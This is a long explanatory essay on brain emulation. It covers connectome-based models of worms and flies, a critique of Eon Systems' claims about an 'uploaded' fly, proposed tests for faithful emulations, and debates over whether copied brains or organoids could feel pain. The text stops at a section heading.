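In 1986, a group in Cambridge published a nearly complete wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In the forty years since, researchers have not managed to turn the map into a working copy of the animal. Fruit flies have given better results, although the most famous of these, a virtual fly that its makers called an upload, showed much less than it seemed to.

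### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Volunteers founded OpenWorm in 2011 to simulate the whole worm in software. *OpenWorm*, a 2018 overview, describes how they connected a neuron simulator to a model of the worm's body moving through fluid or gel. In 2014 one of the founders steered a Lego robot with a simplified version of the wiring, and journalists wrote that a worm's mind was now in a machine. The robot backed away from obstacles, but cheap toys can do that too.

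The most complete attempt so far is probably BAAIWorm, which Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons, each with a realistic shape. The team adjusted the strengths of the connections until the neurons' activity rose and fell together in much the same patterns as in living worms. The neurons control a soft body in a simulated fluid and receive signals from what the body senses as it moves. The model heads towards food in a zigzag, as a real worm does.

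*From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review, suggests that such a model could replace some experiments on living worms and guide the design of small, robust networks for robots. But BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons, so it falls far short of the 90% that a minimal emulation requires. Finding food is also a small part of what a worm does, since worms mate, lay eggs and learn to avoid bacteria that have made them ill.

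The wiring was not enough partly because it leaves out how each neuron responds to its inputs. In most of the worm's neurons, voltage rises and falls smoothly rather than in spikes, and modellers have to find out separately how much signal each neuron passes on.

The map also misses some signals. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time while recording from the rest of the worm's head. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, and the signals differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference came from chemicals that travel outside the synapses.

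Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, which can reach neurons that have no synapse with the sender. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of this "wireless" network, based on which genes each neuron uses and which peptides activate which receptors. The network is dense, and several of its hubs are neurons that few people had studied.

Davy Deng, who works on digital brains at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that the worm's history shows wiring alone contains too little information. He wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Forty years of failure do not prove his point, since few people have worked on the problem and they may have modelled the worm badly. The measurements by Randi and colleagues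 are better evidence.

### How a model turns synapses into spikes

Jakob Macke, who helped to build a model of the fly's visual system, told Michigan Public (2024) that a connectome shows how information could flow from one place to another, but not which route it takes. To find the route, modellers need equations for the neurons. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron for a whole fly brain:

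dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and V_rest is its value at rest, −52 millivolts. The input from other neurons is g, also in millivolts. T is the time the voltage takes to leak back towards rest (20 milliseconds), and τ is the time the input takes to fade (5 milliseconds). When another neuron spikes, g changes after a short delay by

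w = ±0.275 millivolts × the number of synapses between the two neurons,

with a plus sign if the sender is excitatory and a minus sign if it is inhibitory. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes, returns to −52 and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

Suppose a resting neuron receives one spike from a neuron that has 100 excitatory synapses onto it. The input g jumps to 27.5 millivolts but fades before the voltage can rise by that much. According to the equations, the voltage rises by at most about 0.157 times the jump, or 4.3 millivolts, about nine milliseconds after the jump. It reaches only −47.7 millivolts before decaying back toward rest.

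If two such neurons spike together, the peak rise is 8.7 millivolts, which exceeds the 7 millivolts needed, so the receiving neuron fires. If an inhibitory neuron with 50 synapses spikes at the same time, the net input equals that of 150 synapses. The peak rise is then 6.5 millivolts, and the receiving neuron does not fire.

### What the fly model got right

Shiu's team used the connectome and its images to determine which of 127,400 neurons connect, how many synapses join them, and which chemical each neuron probably releases, which determines whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. They assumed that all neurons were otherwise the same, including their firing threshold, their timing and the strength of a single synapse. They ignored the neurons' shapes and assumed that no neuron fires unless stimulated.

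Most of the numbers came from earlier work on flies. The team chose only the 0.275 millivolts, which they set so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube (the proboscis), at about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then compared the model with living flies, mostly by using light to switch particular neurons on or off.

| Question | Correct predictions |
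|---|---|
| Do ten cell types known to respond to sugar do so in the model? | 10 of 10 |
| Can each of those ten start feeding by itself? | 8 of 10 |
| Does feeding weaken without each of five types known to be necessary? | 3 of 5 |
| Does activating a cell type lift the proboscis? | 101 of 106 |
| Does silencing six types reduce the response to water? | 5 of 6 |
| Does silencing five other types leave that response unchanged? | 4 of 5 |

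The result for 106 cell types is less impressive than it looks. Only 14 of them lifted the proboscis in living flies, so answering "no" for every type would have been right 87% of the time. The model's positive predictions are more impressive. It picked out 11 types and was right about ten of them, while picking 11 at random would have found one or two.

Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% held. Without the screen of 106 cell types, the figure was 84%.

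The strongest evidence comes from predictions that people would be unlikely to make by looking at the wiring diagram. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the fly's antennae connect directly to a neuron involved in grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that the first group would activate the grooming neuron strongly and the second would not, and recordings confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's signal, but the team has not tested that explanation in flies.

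The model also predicted that a type of taste neuron previously linked to attraction would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not strong sugar, and living flies behaved that way.

The result clearly depended partly on the wiring. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, activating the sugar neurons drove MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 when the strengths were correct. Moderate errors in the strength of a synapse mattered less. Raising the 0.275 millivolts by 30% reduced the accuracy from 91% to 88%, and lowering it by 30% reduced the accuracy to 85%.

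Getting the sign of a connection wrong mattered more. Glutamate can be excitatory or inhibitory in flies, and the team assumed it was always inhibitory. When they made it excitatory, false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding.

Some of the model's failures probably come from what it leaves out. Neurons of a type called Phantom trigger feeding in living flies but not in the model. They probably do this by silencing another inhibitory neuron that normally suppresses feeding. In the model every neuron is silent at rest, so there is no inhibition to remove. Another type, Usnea, probably works through neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include.

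These results support a fairly strong claim about two reflexes, feeding and antennal grooming, over periods of one second. We learn little from them about courtship, navigation or anything else that depends on the fly's history. The model includes 127,400 of the roughly 139,000 neurons in the connectome, which passes the 90% threshold for a minimal emulation. But it gives all neurons the same properties, so it arguably fails the requirement to represent different cell types.

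Other modellers estimate the missing values by training the network. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of 64 types of neuron from the fly's visual system. They fixed its connections to match the connectome and trained 734 unknown values until the network could detect motion. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the network accurately predicted which neurons in living flies respond to different sights.

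That method requires modellers to know what a circuit is for, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to copy intelligence without understanding it. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the challenge will be to extend the method to a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do.

### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards pieces of banana, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. An animation of the fly's brain activity plays beside it. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and said it had 91% behaviour accuracy.

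The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more careful. Shiu, who now works there, and his colleagues joined his brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from X-ray scans. Every 15 milliseconds the system goes through the same steps:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the corresponding sensory neurons.
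2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. Software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain and turns their activity into instructions such as "walk forward" or "turn left".
4. The body carries out the instruction, which changes what the fly senses.

Most of what looks lifelike comes from the body model. Programs already trained to imitate real flies coordinated its six legs, and the brain model only determined when it walked and where it turned. A real fly controls the details of movement with about 15,000 neurons in its ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's system lacks. Eon also used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the fly's brain to its body.

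The engineers also set by hand how strongly each command neuron would affect the body. They describe the visual system's activity, which is prominent in the video, as "somewhat decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed critique, argues that a short script could have produced nearly the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The developers of NeuroMechFly had already shown similar behaviour without a connectome. The critique accepts that Eon's brain model may have been doing something useful, but the video cannot show whether it was. Andregg has replied that uploading comes in levels. The critique points out that, by that standard, Shiu's brain model was already a partial upload in 2024, before it had a body.

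Cuarto Poder, a Mexican newspaper, reported that Eon's virtual fly reproduces behaviour with 91% accuracy. Eon's technical account includes no measurement of how accurately the fly behaves. The figure matches the share of Shiu's 164 predictions that held in 2024, but many of those predictions were about whether a neuron responds, not what a fly does.

The other figure in circulation, 95%, appeared in the announcement reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. The announcement applied it to the 2024 model, which it said had no body, but the news site ForkLog later applied it to "the simulated fly". Neither account explains the figure, but it probably comes from the proboscis screen, where 101 of 106 answers (95%) were correct. Nobody has published an accuracy figure for the fly in the video.

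In *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*, Nemitz (2026) repeated a claim that the fly was a real copy of a biological brain and not an agent based on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. It is fair to say that the brain model did not use reinforcement learning, since it had no training. But the controllers that move the legs learned their skills by imitation.

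Neuroscientists soon showed that a convincing walk is weak evidence that a copied wiring diagram behaves like a brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) used a model of the worm's 302 neurons to control a fly's body. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the body to the worm's sensory neurons, then used reinforcement learning to train a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. Although worms have no legs, the hybrid walked very much like a fly.

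This experiment shows that a trained network can make almost any brain model look good, but it does not reproduce Eon's system, which used hand-made links between brain and body. One of the paper's reviewers objected that the result might not be as meaningless as Brunton's team claims, because the worm's neurons produce rhythms and walking is rhythmic. Another asked for the obvious comparison, a randomly connected network in place of the worm's. Brunton's team expects it to work equally well but has not tried it.

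### The male fly's nerve cord

On 3 September 2026, researchers at the Janelia Research Campus and Google released a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, which removes one of Eon's excuses. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that the map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, making it the largest so far by number of neurons. It includes the ventral nerve cord, so modellers can follow a signal from the eyes or antennae through the brain to the motor neurons. Comparing it with the existing maps of females will also show how much wiring varies between individuals.

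Within days, programmers had trained versions of it to play video games, including Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the source code behind such demonstrations and concludes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of those he could check lack a full loop from sensation to movement.

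In a real loop, the game's images would activate the fly's visual neurons, the activity would spread along the mapped connections, and the motor neurons would determine the move. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw, so it failed on other tracks. Some programmers added a flexible network on top of the connectome and trained it, but such a network could learn the game more or less regardless of the wiring beneath it. Others trained the connection strengths, which replaces the fly's values with ones that suit the game. Mineault thinks that getting the full loop to work in an intact connectome is an unsolved research problem.

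Including the nerve cord helps, because modellers no longer have to link a few command neurons directly to a ready-made walking pattern. But the map of the nervous system does not include muscles, so modellers still have to work out which muscle each motor neuron controls and how hard that muscle pulls. Brunton and colleagues say researchers have identified only some of the thousands of sensory and motor neurons involved.

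### What the wiring leaves out

A synapse count is only a rough guide to a connection's strength and speed. The fly model worked despite this partly because the team tested it on strong, simple signals and mainly checked whether a neuron responded. This imprecision would matter more for a computation that depends on exact timing or small differences between inputs.

Shiu's model also leaves out neuromodulators. A hungry fly and a well-fed fly have the same wiring but respond differently to sugar. The model has no hunger, sleepiness or sexual arousal, so its average response to sugar is the same every time.

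A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* notes that artificial neural networks keep working when engineers delete connections or store the numbers less precisely, and argues that brains should be at least as robust because they have to work in noisier conditions. The commenter also expects individual neurons to matter less in bigger brains, which would make human brains easier to copy with simple neuron models.

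Another commenter replied that networks tolerate many small, independent errors because these tend to cancel out, whereas a missing chemical signal affects every neuron that depends on it in the same direction. A tenth of a milligram of LSD can alter someone's perception for hours. This argument is better because redundancy protects a copy against random tracing errors but cannot replace a mechanism the modellers left out.

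Flies may also be an easier test than mammals. Fly brains vary little from one fly to the next, and Mineault points out that their wiring determines much of a fly's behavior, whereas more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex. A model that does well on a fly's inborn feeding reflex could therefore do badly on a learned human skill.

For AGI, learning is the biggest omission. A fly that smells an odour just before an electric shock will avoid that odour afterwards. The odour activates a small set of neurons in a region called the mushroom body, the shock releases dopamine there, and the combination weakens the synapses that would have led the fly to approach. A simple version of the rule is

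change in w = −k × (odour activity) × (dopamine),

where k determines how fast the fly learns. In Shiu's model w never changes, so k is zero, and dopamine neurons count as ordinary excitatory neurons. The model could receive a thousand shocks and would still approach. Andregg acknowledges that Eon's fly has no plasticity and cannot form long-term memories.

To add the rule, modellers need to choose a value for k and know how close together in time the odour and the dopamine must be, what reverses the change and how long it lasts. The answers differ between parts of the mushroom body. Other synapses follow other rules, some of which strengthen connections instead of weakening them.

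Small mistakes in the rules would also add up. If an error made a group of synapses 0.1% stronger every hour, nobody would notice in a short test, but after 30 days the synapses would be about twice as strong unless something corrected the error. Real brains have mechanisms that keep activity within limits, and a copy would need those too.

Januszewski and Jain describe a study led by Columbia University that combined a connectome of part of an elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data to explain how the circuit learns to predict sensory signals. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. But it covers one circuit whose function was known, and a human brain has many circuits whose functions nobody knows.

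### How to recognise a faithful emulation

A good test is one that a bad model would fail. The simplest is to withhold some recordings from the modellers and check how well the model predicts them. Researchers can already do this with larval zebrafish, using a shared set of recordings called ZAPBench, and Januszewski and Jain say a preliminary dataset now combines activity and wiring from the same fish. Researchers should report the model's score alongside that of a crude guess, such as predicting that nothing changes, just as the 95% on the proboscis screen means little without the 87%.

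Predicting activity is not enough, though. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings alone often fit many different models. Suppose neuron C drives both A and B, so A and B are always active together. A model that wrongly connects A to B could predict the recordings perfectly. If researchers then activate only A, B fires in the model but not in the animal.

A more revealing test is to disturb the network and measure how it responds. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes such a test on simulated worm neurons. The researchers stimulated each of a core set of neurons in turn, measured how far the others moved from their resting values, and compared the results with a map of the same measurements in living worms. An emulation should match such a map for neurons that were not used to fit the emulation, with errors no larger than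 the variation between trials.

If a model has a body, modellers should settle how its brain connects to its muscles before the test begins. They should then replace the connectome in turn with a shuffled one, a random network and a simple script, and repeat the test each time. If the virtual fly behaves equally well, the connectome contributes nothing. They could also remove a virtual leg. Real flies that lose a leg soon walk differently, and an emulation should adjust without anyone retraining its controllers.

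Modellers need to test learning separately. An emulated fly should take about as many shocks as a real one to learn to avoid an odour, and forget at about the same rate. It should also fail to learn when modellers remove an enzyme that living flies need for learning.

The hardest test would check whether a scan preserves what an individual has learned. One group of researchers would train some flies to avoid one odour and the rest to avoid another, then pass the brains to a second group without revealing how each fly was trained. The second group would scan and emulate the brains and see which odour each copy avoided. With five flies, all five results would match the training by chance only about 3% of the time. The first complete fly map took 33 person-years of proofreading, so even five flies would be a large project, though scanning only the mushroom body and its connections might be enough.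 If the copies chose at random, either the scan did not capture the memory or the model could not use it, and a person copied by the same method would probably lose their memories too.

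## Whether the result would feel anything

An emulated fly that learned to avoid an odour after electric shocks would show that its makers had copied how flies learn, but not that the shocks hurt. Philosophers usually call a being conscious if there is "something it is like" to be that being, a phrase Thomas Nagel made famous in 1974. A conscious being can suffer if some of its experiences feel bad.

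AGI does not obviously require the capacity to feel. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), describes intelligence as broadly a matter of doing things. An emulated scientist who felt nothing could run a laboratory just as well as one who had feelings, but could not be hurt by a pain study or by being left alone for a simulated century.

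### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists believe that mental states depend on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Several theories of consciousness fit this view. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain shares it with many specialised systems at once. To judge whether a chatbot is conscious, researchers have to choose between these theories and look for the features the chosen theory requires. A faithful copy of a brain would have the features required by all of them, because it would be organised in the same way as the brain. If any functionalist theory is right about what is enough for consciousness, the copy would be conscious.

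The best-known argument for this conclusion comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that any system with the same detailed organisation as a conscious brain has the same experiences. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the hurt of a headache.) He starts by assuming the opposite:

1. Suppose a silicon robot has exactly the same organisation as your brain but feels nothing.
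2. Surgeons could turn your brain into the robot's by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every input just as the neuron did. Your behaviour would never change.
3. Since you are conscious and the robot is not, your experience must either vanish suddenly along the way or fade gradually.
4. If it vanished suddenly, the replacement of one neuron could wipe out a whole field of experience. No known law of nature has a jump like that.
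5. If it faded, then at some halfway stage you would see dull pink while sincerely judging that you saw bright red. You would be reasoning perfectly well and yet be wrong about almost everything you felt.
6. A rational being with nothing wrong with its thinking could not be so mistaken about its own experience.
7. So your experience would neither vanish nor fade, and the robot is conscious after all.

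Critics mostly attack step 6. Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see, but Chalmers says their reasoning is impaired, whereas the halfway person's is not. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports the philosopher Ned Block's reply that if chips cannot support experience, then the halfway person's introspection is faulty. Chalmers calls the person healthy only because their organisation is unchanged, but the dispute is about whether organisation is all that matters.

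Searle, another critic, imagined the patient going blind and trying to cry out, while hearing their own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers has a good answer. The patient's horror would be a new thought, and nothing in the brain could correspond to it, since the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before.

Mogensen replies differently, by supposing that an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that only brain activity counts. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the organ is still a brain. Halfway through, there is no fact about whether the person has the original vivid experience, but they definitely don't have a duller one. So the experience doesn't fade, and replacing no single neuron ends it. This reply implies that there can be no fact about whether someone feels anything at all. That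 is hard to accept, because even when a headache is mild, it seems that someone either has it or doesn't.

Chalmers says that his opponents have to accept something implausible, and he is right. He does not claim to have a proof.

The argument so far shows only that the robot feels something. To argue that it feels the same as you, Chalmers imagines a silicon duplicate of part of your brain, with a switch that selects which version is in use. If the duplicate produced blue where your neurons produced red, an apple would switch between looking red and looking blue whenever someone flipped the switch, yet you would never notice, which he finds absurd. By the same reasoning, a copy's pain would be as bad as the original's, although Mogensen says Chalmers now considers this argument weaker than the first.

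Both arguments apply only to a copy that matches the brain closely enough to preserve everything the brain is disposed to do. Seth doubts that silicon could match it that closely. Neurons signal with nitric oxide, which passes straight through cell membranes, so chips would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. Some neurons also appear to fire to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals from their own metabolism. If Seth is right, a perfect replacement may be impossible. Chalmers's principle could still be true, but it concerns only perfect copies, so we could not use it to determine whether an imperfect copy felt anything.

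### Simulated storms and simulated calculators

In 1980 Searle argued that simulating a process does not produce it. A computer model of a storm does not make anything wet, and he saw no reason to expect a computer model of a brain to produce a mind. Seth applies the point to copied brains in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), arguing that an emulation, however detailed, will be conscious only if consciousness is a form of computation.

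Some simulations do produce what they simulate, though. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add. Addition needs only the right organisation, whereas a storm needs water and wind, so we have to know whether consciousness is more like addition or a storm. Searle's example doesn't settle this, but it does show that functionalists need an argument, and Chalmers has provided one.

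Seth also sees something of a contradiction in the hope of uploading a mind. He says that if the copy must include very fine biological detail, then something other than computation probably matters. But modellers might need that detail just to get the computation right, because they do not know in advance which features of a neuron affect its signals.

### Integrated information theory

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) also implies that a copy on an ordinary computer would have little or no consciousness. It holds that an experience is the pattern of causes and effects inside a physical system. Φ (phi) measures how much of that pattern would be lost if the system were split into independent parts.

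*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) illustrates how its theory differs from functionalism with three small systems that count coins. They give the same outputs and pass through equivalent states, but they have different causal structures because their parts affect one another differently. Under this theory, a system in which signals never loop back cannot be conscious, whatever it computes.

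Processors in a conventional computer fetch numbers from memory, change them and put them back, so two model neurons can be strongly connected in the program even though the transistors that store them barely affect each other. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that such a computer would probably divide into many parts without any meaningful causal structure of their own, whatever software it ran. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), integrated information theory implies that even a flawless simulation of a human brain would not be conscious.

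IIT does not rule out consciousness in silicon. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that the theory is about what a physical system can do to itself, not the abstract computation it performs. A machine whose physical parts affected one another as neurons do could therefore be as conscious as a brain. The same scan might produce a conscious person on one machine but not on another, even if both answered every question identically.

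The theory is highly controversial. In 2014 Aaronson showed that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have more Φ than a human brain, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has reason to doubt what the theory implies about computers too.

### The argument from living bodies

Seth thinks being alive probably matters for feeling. In his view, what we perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. The brain's most important guesses are about its own body, because it has to keep quantities such as heart rate and blood oxygen within safe limits. Emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how well it is doing this. Each neuron also works to stay alive by constantly rebuilding itself. An emulation would calculate the effects of all this work without doing it, and stopping the simulated heart would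 not damage the computer.

This is a plausible explanation of why some experiences feel bad, so it bears on suffering. It is less convincing as an argument that only living things can feel. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Seth also points out that everything most people agree is conscious is alive, but until recently there were hardly any other candidates. He acknowledges that he has no conclusive argument and that most experts do not share his view.

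### Why tissue might be the greater worry

These views have very different implications for copies and for tissue:

| View | Faithful copy on an ordinary computer | Living tissue in a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | As conscious as the original | Conscious only if its organisation is right, which is unlikely in today's cultures |
| Searle | The program alone would not make it conscious | Could be conscious if it has the brain's causal powers |
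| IIT | Little or no consciousness | Probably some, if its neurons form loops |
| Seth | Not conscious unless the machine is in some sense alive | Could be conscious, although being alive is not enough |

According to all four views, a whole human brain could be conscious if a machine kept it active. The views differ on whether software could be conscious, and they leave it uncertain whether small pieces of tissue could be.

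Someone who rejects functionalism therefore has less reason to worry about copies, but may have more reason to worry about organoids. For example, Chomanski cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness might depend on how neurons convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back. Neurons in a dish carry out this conversion, which a computer only simulates. Seth says we should worry more about consciousness emerging by accident in organoids than in the next language models.

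He does not say that today's organoids are conscious, and his theory gives a reason to doubt it. An organoid in a dish has no heart to regulate or body to feed, so it lacks much of what he uses to explain feelings. He calls organoids an interesting test of whether a brain needs a body to be conscious.

### What organoids have done so far

In 2019 Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reported that human brain organoids developed rhythmic waves of activity over about ten months. The team also trained software to estimate the age of premature babies from recordings of their brain activity. When they gave it recordings from organoids, its estimates rose with the organoids' age.

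The organoid result shows that human neurons can organise some of their activity without a body. It does not show that the organoids had a baby's experiences, because the software compared only a few features of their activity, such as the timing of bursts. Rhythms alone are also poor evidence of consciousness, since the brain produces strong rhythms in dreamless sleep and under anaesthetic.

To treat epilepsy, surgeons sometimes disconnect most of one side of a child's brain but leave it in place with its blood supply. In 2025 Michele Colombo and colleagues reported that the disconnected cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep, even when the children were awake. That tissue is much larger and better organised than any organoid, so the finding is some reason to doubt that organoids are conscious. It does not rule out consciousness, because slow waves can also occur in people who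 are conscious.

Learning tells us even less, since programs that presumably feel nothing play Pong far better than DishBrain's neurons did.

A more worrying kind of organoid carries pain signals. In 2025 Pașca's group at Stanford linked four organoids to model the pathway from sensory neurons through the spinal cord to the cortex. When they added capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, activity spread along the whole pathway. Pașca said that the tissue did not feel pain, because other parts of the brain would have to process the signals for anyone to experience something unpleasant. This fits what scientists know about pain in people, but his reassurance would be weaker if researchers added those parts.

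### A worked example

A common way to act under uncertainty is to multiply the harm an experiment might do by the probability that it does it. Consider again the painkiller study, in which 20 living mice would suffer 20 hours of pain in all. If the team instead runs an emulated mouse N times for an hour each, and p is the probability that it feels pain as a living mouse does, then

expected hours of pain = p × N.

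| Probability that the emulation feels pain | 200 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 hours | 2,500 hours |
| 1% | 2 hours | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.2 hours | 10 hours |

With 200 runs, the emulation is the kinder choice if p is below 10%. With 10,000 runs, p has to be below 0.2%.

To estimate p, one multiplies the probability that the right program is enough for consciousness by the probability that, if so, this emulation is accurate enough. Someone who puts both at 50% gets 25%. Someone who agrees with Seth might put the first at 2% and the second at 50%, which gives 1%. At 200 runs, these two people should choose differently, and no experiment has shown which of them is right.

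Opinion surveys are of little help. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. But the question was about AI in general, and few of the researchers study consciousness.

For tissue, we also have to guess how intense any suffering would be. The rack of 20 CL1 units in Singapore would run for about 87,600 culture-hours in six months. If there is a 0.1% chance that the cultures suffer, at 1% of the intensity of a mouse in pain, the expected harm equals about 0.9 hours of a mouse's pain. With a 5% chance and 10% of the intensity, it equals 438 hours. Nobody has evidence to justify choosing one estimate over the other.

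An average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. If p is 25% and the team runs the emulation 10,000 times, there is a 25% chance that every run hurts and a 75% chance that none does. Someone who particularly wants to avoid the worst outcome should be more cautious than someone who considers only the average.

Weighing harm by its probability could also rule out almost any big computation, because with enough runs even a one-in-a-billion chance of pain produces a large expected harm. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests taking precautions only when the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility, and keeping them proportionate to the risk. A faithful emulation of a mouse should qualify, since functionalism is a widely held view, but today's cell cultures probably should not. Birch and Heather Browning have proposed that a working brainstem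 that produces cycles of sleep and waking be treated as a warning sign in organoids.

Reasonable precautions need not stop the research. A team that put p at 25% could still run the emulated mouse 80 times before the expected pain exceeded that of the 20 living mice. Companies that build organoid computers could leave out pain pathways and brainstem tissue, which the computers do not obviously need.

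### Could any observation settle it?

Asking the copy would not settle whether it feels anything. *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011) retells Moravec's story of a surgeon who replaces a patient's brain with software layer by layer, removing each layer only after the patient confirms that she feels no change. But if the software accurately reproduces what each layer did, she will say this whether or not her experience is fading. The same is true of Chalmers's switch. A copied person would also remember the original's headaches and know how to talk about them, so even a moving description of pain would prove little.

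Shores hopes that emulation could help to test theories of the mind. Success would show that thought and behaviour can be reproduced on a computer, but it would be evidence of experience only to someone who already believed that experience accompanies thought and behaviour. Repeated failure might be more informative. If emulations kept going wrong until modellers included the neurons' metabolism, that would strengthen Seth's claim that what brains do is inseparable from what they are.

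*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that the outcome of the dispute will depend on which theory best explains consciousness in humans. Researchers can at least compare human brain activity with what people report. In 2025 a large collaboration published a test of IIT and global workspace theory on 256 people, using predictions that supporters of both theories had agreed on in advance. Some of each theory's predictions failed.

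More experiments like this could eliminate some theories, but they are unlikely to decide between functionalism and the view that life is necessary, because every human volunteer has both the right organisation and living tissue. Separating the two would require a person with a large artificial part in their brain, and if that part worked perfectly, the person would report that nothing had changed, whichever view was correct.

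Tissue may be easier to investigate. Researchers can send a magnetic pulse into a patient's brain and measure how complex the response is. This test distinguishes conscious from unconscious people very well, even when they cannot speak. An electrical version could work on organoids. Scientists calibrated the test on whole human brains, so a simple response would not prove that an organoid felt nothing, but a response as complex as a waking person's would be a strong reason to stop the experiment.

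## Whether revulsion would stop the research

Nobody can yet show whether a copied brain or a dish of neurons feels anything, so public attitudes may affect the research sooner than evidence about consciousness does. Surveys have found divided opinion about uploading and broad support for medical work on brain organoids. People disagree about whether the research would change much if the public came to find it revolting.

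### The case that someone will build it anyway

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out what he called the technological completion conjecture in several works, including *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, the idea is that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development does not stop.

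Brains are physical objects, so it is presumably possible to copy one or keep one working in a machine. A copy could offer dying people a hope of survival, companies a new kind of worker and governments an advantage over their rivals. A ban would fail if even one group anywhere ignored it.

If n groups can build something and each independently has a 95% chance of refusing, the chance that they all refuse is 0.95^n, which is 77% for five groups but only 8% for fifty. The number of capable groups tends to grow as tools get cheaper. The refusals would not be independent, though, because people who share a culture tend to share its disgust. That shared disgust makes unanimous refusal more likely within one country, but has less effect across countries with different attitudes.

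The conjecture is also weaker than it may sound. It sets no date, so no period of restraint could refute it. It also concerns only what people are able to do, which can differ from what they choose to do. For example, surgeons have been able to transplant a monkey's head since 1970, but doctors have not adopted the operation as a treatment.

The conjecture assumes that development does not cease, which could mean two things. If it means that people keep developing technology in general, a ban on copying brains would only delay the copying, because better microscopes and chips would keep making it easier. If it means that people keep trying to copy brains, the conjecture is close to a truism, and revulsion could still make them give up. Only the first reading gives opponents of the research a reason to despair. Even on that reading, *The Future of Humanity* considers extinction, recurrent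 collapse and a plateau as possible futures, and any of these could end development before anyone had copied a brain.

Inevitability and restraint are compatible over different periods. If the chance that someone builds a technology is h each year, the chance that nobody has built it after t years is

(1 − h)^t.

If the yearly chance of developing the technology, h, is 1%, the chance that it still doesn't exist is 61% after 50 years and less than 1% after 500. A taboo that reduced h from 5% to 1% would lengthen the time until the technology is as likely as not to exist from about 14 years to about 69. That delay would not satisfy someone who thinks copying a person is always wrong. But if machine learning produces AGI in the meantime, copying brains will not be the first way anyone achieves it.

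### The case that societies can hold back

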